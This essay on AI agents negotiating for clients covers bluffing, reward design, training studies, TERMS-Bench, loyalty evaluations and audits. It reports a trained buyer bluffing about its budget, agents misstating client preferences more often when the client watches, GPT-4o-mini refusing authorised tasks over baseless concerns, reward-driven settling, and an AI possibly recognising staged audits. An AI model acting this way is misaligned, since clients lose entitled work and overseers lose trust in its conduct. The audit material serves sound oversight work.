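Bluffing earns the buyer $188 more if sellers believe it and costs her the same once they stop. A private seller may well believe a bluff, but dealers who regularly face the AI won't for long, so a firm with many clients has a commercial reason to ban bluffing. But honest ultimatums end without a deal twice as often as bluffs here, because the AI can't come back with a better price. An AI that may not bluff should therefore seldom call an offer final, particularly for someone who needs the car. It can bid $8,500 without saying what it will do next.

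The figures in the table also hold only if the bluff doesn't drive the seller away. In the example with the $9,000 offer, countering with $8,500 had a 15% chance of losing him. Suppose bluffing that the bid is final raises that to 20%. His chance of accepting would then have to rise from 60% to 70% for the bluff to break even. If the chance of losing him rises to 25%, the bluff would leave the buyer worse off even if every seller who stayed accepted $8,500. She would average $1,125, less than the $1,150 she could expect without bluffing.

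Current agents don't seem to gain much from such tactics. Pan and colleagues found that agents presented a client's flexible preference as fixed in 17% of negotiations when the client was present and 3% when she wasn't. Doing so correlated only weakly with their payouts (0.08). Inventing urgency, such as by threatening to turn to other buyers in a game that had none, had almost no correlation with payouts. A better-timed bluff might do more, and correlations could miss some benefit, but on this evidence a client gives up little by forbidding these tactics.

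An honest AI needs a policy for direct questions about its client's limit. If the dealer asks whether the buyer could pay $9,500, the AI can't say no when the answer is yes. It also can't answer only when her limit is low, because dealers would soon work out that a refusal means the limit is high. It has to decline every time, even for clients who would benefit from proving that they can't pay more. Their interests conflict with those of clients with higher limits, and the provider should explain the rule to both groups before they sign up.

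## How can the right balance be trained and checked?

A client's instructions only adjust habits that an AI already has from its training. Developers can shape those habits with reinforcement learning, in which the model negotiates thousands of times, a program gives each result a score (called a reward), and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The reward for an impasse largely determines how much risk the AI will take.

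### Four ways to score a negotiation

Take the buyer with the $10,000 limit, whose AI makes one final offer to a seller whose minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from $7,000 to $10,000. Different rewards would lead the AI to very different offers:

| What the reward counts | Offer it favours | Chance of a deal | Buyer's average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals closed | $10,000 or more | 100% | $0 or less |
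| Savings on closed deals only | Just over $7,000 | Almost none | Almost $0 |
| Surplus, with an impasse as zero | $8,500 | 50% | $750 |
| Surplus, minus $1,000 for an impasse | $9,000 | 67% | $667 |

An AI that earns a point for every deal has no reason to offer less than its $10,000 limit. It also has no reason to stay within that limit unless something else in the reward enforces it.

Rewarding savings on completed purchases has the opposite effect. A developer might do this accidentally by deleting failed negotiations from the training data and training the model to copy the cheapest remaining purchases, most of which came from very low bids.

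Counting an impasse as zero fixes this, and the AI then maximises expected surplus. That suits a buyer who is neutral about risk and loses only the deal. Suppose an impasse would also cost her $1,000 in car rental. Her average gain after rental costs is then $333 if the AI offers $9,000 and $250 if it offers $8,500. In this example, each dollar that an impasse costs her raises the best offer by 50 cents.

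The buyer with square-root utility also wanted a $9,000 offer, although she faced no rental bill. A developer might therefore use a penalty for impasse as a substitute for caution, but the two lead to the same offer only at her $10,000 limit. If her limit were $8,500, she would want to offer $8,000, but the $1,000 penalty would lead the AI to offer $8,250. At the original limit, the penalty also makes a purchase at $10,900 score better than no purchase. That ranking is right if an impasse would cost her $1,000, but harmful if the developer added the penalty only to get more deals.

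A more direct way to build in caution is to reward the AI with the square root of the buyer's gain. Because training maximises the average reward, the shape of the reward curve affects how much risk the AI learns to take, even when the developer chose it for another reason. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on six tasks, including price haggling and job offers. To make scores comparable between easy and hard cases, they passed the results of three tasks through an S-shaped curve that is steepest around a fair and efficient agreement.

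Suppose the other side offers a deal worth 0.3 to the AI's client, on a scale from 0 to 1, and she might get 0.6 by holding out. The curve gives 0.16 points for 0.3 and 0.54 points for 0.6. To maximize its expected points, the AI should refuse the offer even if it has only a 30% chance of getting 0.6 and a 70% chance of getting nothing. A risk-neutral negotiator would need a 50% chance. The client would bear the extra impasses, even though nobody chose this appetite for risk on her behalf.

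### What training has achieved so far

Hua and colleagues' training raised the model's average score across the six tasks from 0.389 to 0.619, about level with GPT-5.1. Average scores don't show whether gains come from more deals or better ones, so studies that report deal rates and deal terms separately are more informative.

Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models in two stages. The models first imitated transcripts of another model, DeepSeek-R1, bargaining with itself. They then bargained against GPT-4.1 under reinforcement learning. These are the larger model's results against GPT-4.1 where a bargaining range existed, with the last column multiplying the two before it:

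| Role and stage | Agreement rate | Share of the surplus per deal | Share per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, untrained | 97% | 23% | 23% |
| Buyer, after imitation | 72% | 45% | 32% |
| Buyer, after reinforcement learning | 96% | 22% | 21% |
| Seller, untrained | 97% | 39% | 38% |
| Seller, after imitation | 49% | 58% | 29% |
| Seller, after reinforcement learning | 99% | 40% | 40% |

Bergemann and colleagues conclude that imitation taught the model to hold out for better terms and reinforcement learning taught it to close deals. The better terms from holding out made up for the lost deals when the model was buying, but not when it was selling. A developer who compared only agreement rates would therefore have chosen the wrong version for buyers, while comparing only the terms of closed deals would have led to the wrong choice for sellers.

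They attribute the eagerness to close deals to the reward, which gave the model no points for surplus whether it walked away or accepted a loss. The smaller model's results as a seller fit this explanation. When it negotiated with o3-mini and no good deal existed, the smaller model sold at a loss 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

But the explanation doesn't account for the larger model's results as a buyer. Where a bargaining range existed, the surplus part of the reward equalled the share per attempt, and reinforcement learning lowered that share from 32% to 21%. Up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points were for valid commands and consistent offers. A model that accepts early has fewer chances to lose those points, which may have led the larger model to settle quickly.

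In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) got better results with a reward that scored a bad purchase below no purchase. Their buyer, a larger Qwen3 model, earned its share of the surplus for a deal, zero for an impasse and a negative score for exceeding its budget. On products it had not seen in training, its agreement rate rose from 73% to 92% and its share of the surplus per deal from 24% to 84%. Its rate of exceeding the budget fell from about 10% to 0.1%.

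The agreement rate didn't rise steadily. The model first learned to open with low bids, and soon bid so low that sellers kept walking away. Its average reward levelled off during this phase because a few very cheap purchases made up for the failed deals. It then raised its opening bids. Later it lowered them again but still closed about 90% of deals, which Liu and colleagues attribute to better persuasion. A developer who watched only the average reward could have stopped training when it levelled off, which was when clients were most likely to end up with nothing.

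Some of that persuasion was bluffing. In one transcript, the trained buyer told the seller it could go no higher than $30, though its budget was $56. The reward did not account for honesty, so a provider that forbids such statements in its instructions would also have to penalise them in training.

A third study penalizes the AI for an impasse. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained Google's Gemma 4 models to sell contracts with seven to ten terms. A deal scored between 0 and 1, and an impasse scored −0.3. With this penalty, a seller with an offer worth 0.2 should hold out for 0.6 only if it has at least a 56% chance of getting it, compared with 33% if an impasse scored zero. They fixed the penalty before training and never tuned it. This is reasonable in an experiment, but in a commercial service the size of the penalty would determine how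 much risk every client takes.

Training at the faster of two speeds raised the average score of two models acting as sellers, from 0.525 to 0.601 for one with 12 billion parameters and from 0.542 to 0.623 for one with 31 billion. At the slower speed, about nine tenths of the sellers' gains on completed deals came from the buyers' share, and the two sides' combined gain did not clearly change. At the faster speed, buyers lost only about half of what the sellers gained.

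### Practice against the wrong opponents

An AI learns how far it can push from the opponents it practises against. If it practised only with patient sellers, it would learn to open at $8,000, as in the earlier two-offer example, and would keep doing so with sellers who leave after one refusal.

Liu and colleagues trained an AI buyer against an untrained copy of its own model. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, it reached agreement 75% of the time, compared with 91% for a GPT-5.4 buyer, but earned a higher average reward (0.408 against 0.182). On those figures, a client would do better with the tougher AI unless an impasse cost her about 1.4 times the whole bargaining range on top of the lost deal. With a $2,000 range, that would be about $2,800. Someone who needs a car for a new job might well lose that much.

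A model can also learn habits that work against only some opponents. Tabacof and Joglekar trained one small seller at ten times the slower training speed, using OpenAI models as buyers. Its average score rose, but it scored 0.175 higher against a newer OpenAI model than against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The gap for other versions of that seller was between 0.03 and 0.08. When the faster-trained seller failed to reach a deal, it had kept making counter-offers without conceding anything.

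Rival buyers may matter even more. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers agree on prices and then choose among the deals on offer. One carrier program, trained by reinforcement learning in isolated negotiations, found a shipper in 62% of rounds, but in only 16% once shippers were scarce and it had to compete for them. This program was not a language model, and it could agree on a price and still lose the shipper to a rival. But an AI buyer trained only against sellers with no other customers might also lose deals to rivals.

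Two AIs that train against each other can become greedy. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made initially cooperative models greedy in three games where both players do best by cooperating but each is tempted to take more. A modified method, which also takes account of how each action affects the other player, produced models that cooperated but stopped when the other side exploited them. None of the games involved haggling over a price, but the result suggests that two companies whose negotiators practise on each other could end up with the firm agents of the $100 game, without either company intending it.

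### Fitting the reward to one client

No fixed penalty for impasse suits both the woman with the good alternative across town and the one who starts a job on Monday. A developer can't train a separate model for each client, but it could train one model on many imaginary clients. Each practice negotiation would start with a randomly chosen cost of impasse and attitude to risk. The model would read both in its instructions, and the training program would use them to score the result. Tabacof and Joglekar already do something similar for contract terms by giving each seller random priorities. None of the training studies above varies how cautious the model should be in this way.

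Another option is to train the AI only to predict how sellers will respond, and let a separate rule make the decision using the client's figures, as in the accept-or-continue calculation. The client could change how much risk she accepts without retraining the AI, and an auditor could read the rule. However, the rule would depend heavily on the AI's predictions, and it wouldn't cover the many small choices of tone and timing that also affect whether a seller stays.

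Developers can also train on human judgement. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on bargaining dialogues that people preferred. But preferences collected from many people may not match those of the particular client the AI represents.

### TERMS-Bench and the hidden limit

In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues simulate the counterparty with fixed equations. The counterparty has a hidden limit, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The equations determine every price, acceptance and refusal, and a language model only puts them into words. The AI being tested sees the prices and messages. The evaluator also knows the hidden facts, so they can tell whether a failed negotiation could have succeeded.

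Each AI plays 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. A third are ordinary cases with a bargaining range, a third have a range and a more urgent counterparty, and a third have no range. The six types of counterparty differ in how strongly their prices respond to the AI's recent behaviour and in how much their wording reveals about their stance. Some also behave erratically or use pressure.

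In the 1,200 negotiations with a range, Zhang and colleagues record how often the AI reaches agreement and its average share of the range, both per deal and per attempt. In the 600 without a range, they record how often it agrees anyway. They also ask the AI to estimate the counterparty's hidden traits, and they count forbidden moves, such as offers beyond its own client's limit.

The thirteen models tested date from spring 2026 or earlier. The table shows five of them and a simple program that gives up 30% of its remaining room with every offer.

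| Negotiator | Agreement rate where a deal was possible | Share per deal | Share per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| Simple program | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |

Eleven models reached a deal at least 97% of the time, yet their share per attempt ranged from 0.522 to 0.694. On a $2,000 bargaining range, that difference is $344. Doubao, which reached deals most often, had the lowest share of the eleven.

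Even the share per attempt doesn't show how often an agent loses a possible deal, which a cautious client would want to know. The difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 on that measure could be due to chance, but GLM-5.1 lost seven times as many possible deals. A rental company could use either, but a family buying a house should prefer Claude.

The models almost never agreed to a deal when no good one existed. But they did slightly worse when the counterparty's wording revealed its stance, even though that information should have helped them. Zhang and colleagues think friendly wording led the models to concede too much and pressure made them negotiate worse.

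### Bad guesses or bad decisions?

An AI that wins too little may have misjudged the seller, or it may have judged him correctly and still made a poor offer. To separate these faults, Zhang and colleagues repeat the same negotiations while giving the AI more information. In one version, it receives the best estimate of the seller's hidden traits that the evidence so far allows. In another, it receives the traits themselves. They compare the results with those of a policy they calculated to be best for the simulation.

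Suppose the reference policy would gain $1,000 per car and the AI gains $600. If the AI is given the best possible estimate of the seller's limit, urgency and stance, it gains $650, so $50 of the $400 gap comes from poor inference. If it is given the true values, it gains $850, so another $200 comes from uncertainty that remains even after good inference. The last $150 comes from poor decisions, since the AI falls short by that much even with the true values.

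Poor decisions accounted for 98% of GPT-4o-mini's gap, so a developer should train it to act better on the information it has. Better inference closed only 1% of Claude Opus 4.7's gap, but Claude outperformed the reference policy when given the seller's traits. It would therefore gain little from more practice at inferring sellers' traits, but much more from learning to bargain under uncertainty or from having more information about sellers.

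These scores probably understate the danger of pushing too hard. A simulated counterparty can walk out only after the first few rounds, and only if the latest offer is worse than its limit. It never leaves because another buyer turned up or because a bid offended it. An AI can therefore open with an extreme bid without risking a walkout, which may help explain why so many models closed nearly every possible deal.

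One extension deals with risk more directly by having each AI run a small trading business through a series of negotiations, with the session ending if its cash runs out. Five of the seven models tested survived every session, but Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in one of its four and GPT-4o-mini in half of its sessions. Four sessions is a small sample, but counting bankruptcies is useful because an average can hide a loss that a client couldn't recover from.

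### Can a judge recognise a loyal agent?

TERMS-Bench measures bargaining, but a skilled AI negotiator might still hide an offer from its client or favour a dealer who pays the company that made it. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), written for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, tests for this kind of disloyalty. The AI receives a contract that sets out its duties and a file of what the user has authorised, then responds to 40 consumer scenarios and seven business ones. Fixed rules check clear-cut matters, such as whether the AI gave the user a chance to confirm a transaction. A language model then judges whether a loyal agent would have responded as the AI did overall.

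GPT-4o-mini gave the user a chance to confirm in all 47 scenarios. The judge passed it in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. In some of its failures, the model refused tasks the user had authorised, citing concerns that had no basis in the scenario. An AI negotiator with this habit would keep asking its client about offers she had already told it to accept.

The conflict-of-interest check applied to only three scenarios, which is too few to establish much. GPT-4o-mini passed all three, but an AI that fails half the time would have a one in eight chance of doing the same. Greenwood also notes that nobody has yet measured how much the judge's verdicts vary from run to run.

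More scenarios would help with both problems, but a judge of this kind still couldn't tell from a transcript whether refusing the $9,200 offer was wise, because that depends on what the dealer would have done next. TERMS-Bench can be used to assess that, but only for simulated dealers. The judge can still check whether the AI reported the offer, stayed within its limit and disclosed a commission.

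### Auditing an agent at work

An audit of real negotiations should start with the offers the AI refused. For each one, the log should contain the client's instructions, the offer, the AI's estimate of the chance that refusing would end the talks, and what happened next. The AI must record its estimate before it replies, so that it can't adjust the figure afterwards. The records the AI AGENT Act would require could supply much of this information.

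The auditor can then check the estimates as a group. If the AI put the risk at 25% in each of 400 refusals, it should have lost about 100 of those deals. Chance alone would rarely take the number outside 83 to 117, so 160 lost deals would show that the AI underestimated the risk, even if no single refusal was clearly wrong.

Replays test whether the AI responds properly to its client. An auditor restarts a logged negotiation just before the AI refused $9,200, adds "don't lose this car" to the instructions and runs it several times. If the AI still usually refuses, the instruction isn't working. A replay can change one thing and hold the rest fixed, which the MIT competition could not do because participants wrote whole prompts. But a replay can't show how the real dealer would have answered.

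The auditor should also compare results for different groups of clients, such as those who write in a second language. One group may reach impasse more often just because its members have lower limits. To check whether the wording itself matters, the auditor can replay a negotiation with the client's message rewritten in simpler English, keeping her limit and needs the same, and see whether the AI bargains differently.

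Finally, the auditor should look for signs that the AI favours the provider's interests. A firm that charges $40 a month earns more if talks continue into a second month, so the auditor could check whether refusals become more common just before renewal. If some dealers pay the firm a commission, the AI shouldn't accept higher prices from them than from others selling similar cars. The auditor should repeat these checks after every retraining, since even narrow fine-tuning, such as training the AI to use surrogate goals, can change its behaviour in other situations.

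### How many negotiations are enough?

Suppose a provider updates its AI, and an auditor wants to know whether impasse has risen from 5% to 10% of negotiations. The usual standard is a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed and detects a real rise of this size 80% of the time (its "power"). The number of negotiations needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 435

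The 0.075 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level, and 0.842 comes from the 80% power. With only 100 negotiations in each group, the auditor would miss the rise almost three times in four. Smaller changes need far larger samples:

| Change in the rate of impasse | Negotiations needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 435 |
| 5% to 7% | About 2,200 |
| 5% to 6% | About 8,200 |

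A service with 100,000 negotiations could detect any of these changes overall, but might miss them in a small group of clients. If the auditor tests 20 groups separately, about one test will give a false alarm even if nothing has changed. The formula also assumes that the negotiations are independent, which they aren't if a jump in car prices causes hundreds to fail in the same week.

### The limit that nobody sees

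These sample sizes apply if every negotiation has a bargaining range, or if the auditor knows which ones do. But a seller has good reason to keep his minimum secret even after the talks end, so the auditor may not know. Suppose half the negotiations have no range and therefore fail. If avoidable impasse rises from 5% to 10% of the rest, total impasse rises only from 52.5% to 55%, and the auditor needs more than 6,200 negotiations in each group instead of 435 to detect the change.

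Later events sometimes provide evidence of a seller's real minimum. If a dealer refuses $8,500 and sells the car for $8,400 a week later, he was probably willing to take less than he had claimed, though he may have lowered his minimum in the meantime. A provider that represents both sides would know both limits, but it received them in confidence. The auditor could also ask sellers afterwards, but some would overstate their minimum in case the buyer came back.

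A randomised trial would let an auditor test whether a firmer AI gets better results for clients without knowing any seller's minimum. The provider could give a randomly chosen half of its clients a slightly firmer AI. Both versions would then meet about the same mix of sellers, so the auditor could compare their clients' average surplus, including failed negotiations. Some clients would lose deals because of the version they received, so the provider should ask for consent first.

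Alternatively, the auditor could pose as a seller. An auditor who lists a car and privately decides to accept $8,000 knows which of the AI's refusals were mistakes. But a capable AI might notice that the sale isn't real and bargain more carefully than usual. Benchmarks are even easier to recognise, because real dealers don't ask for offers in a fixed format or ask how urgently the AI thinks they need to sell.

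It is uncertain how much this matters for negotiation, but an audience can clearly change how an AI bargains. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, agents presented a flexible preference as fixed much more often when the client was present. Staged sales should therefore look like ordinary ones and arrive mixed in with them. The auditor can then compare the rates of impasse in staged and real sales of similar cars. A difference wouldn't prove that the AI had recognised the test, since the staged sellers may have bargained differently from real ones. To help tell which explanation is right, the auditor can replay the staged conversations without the details that might have shown that they were staged.
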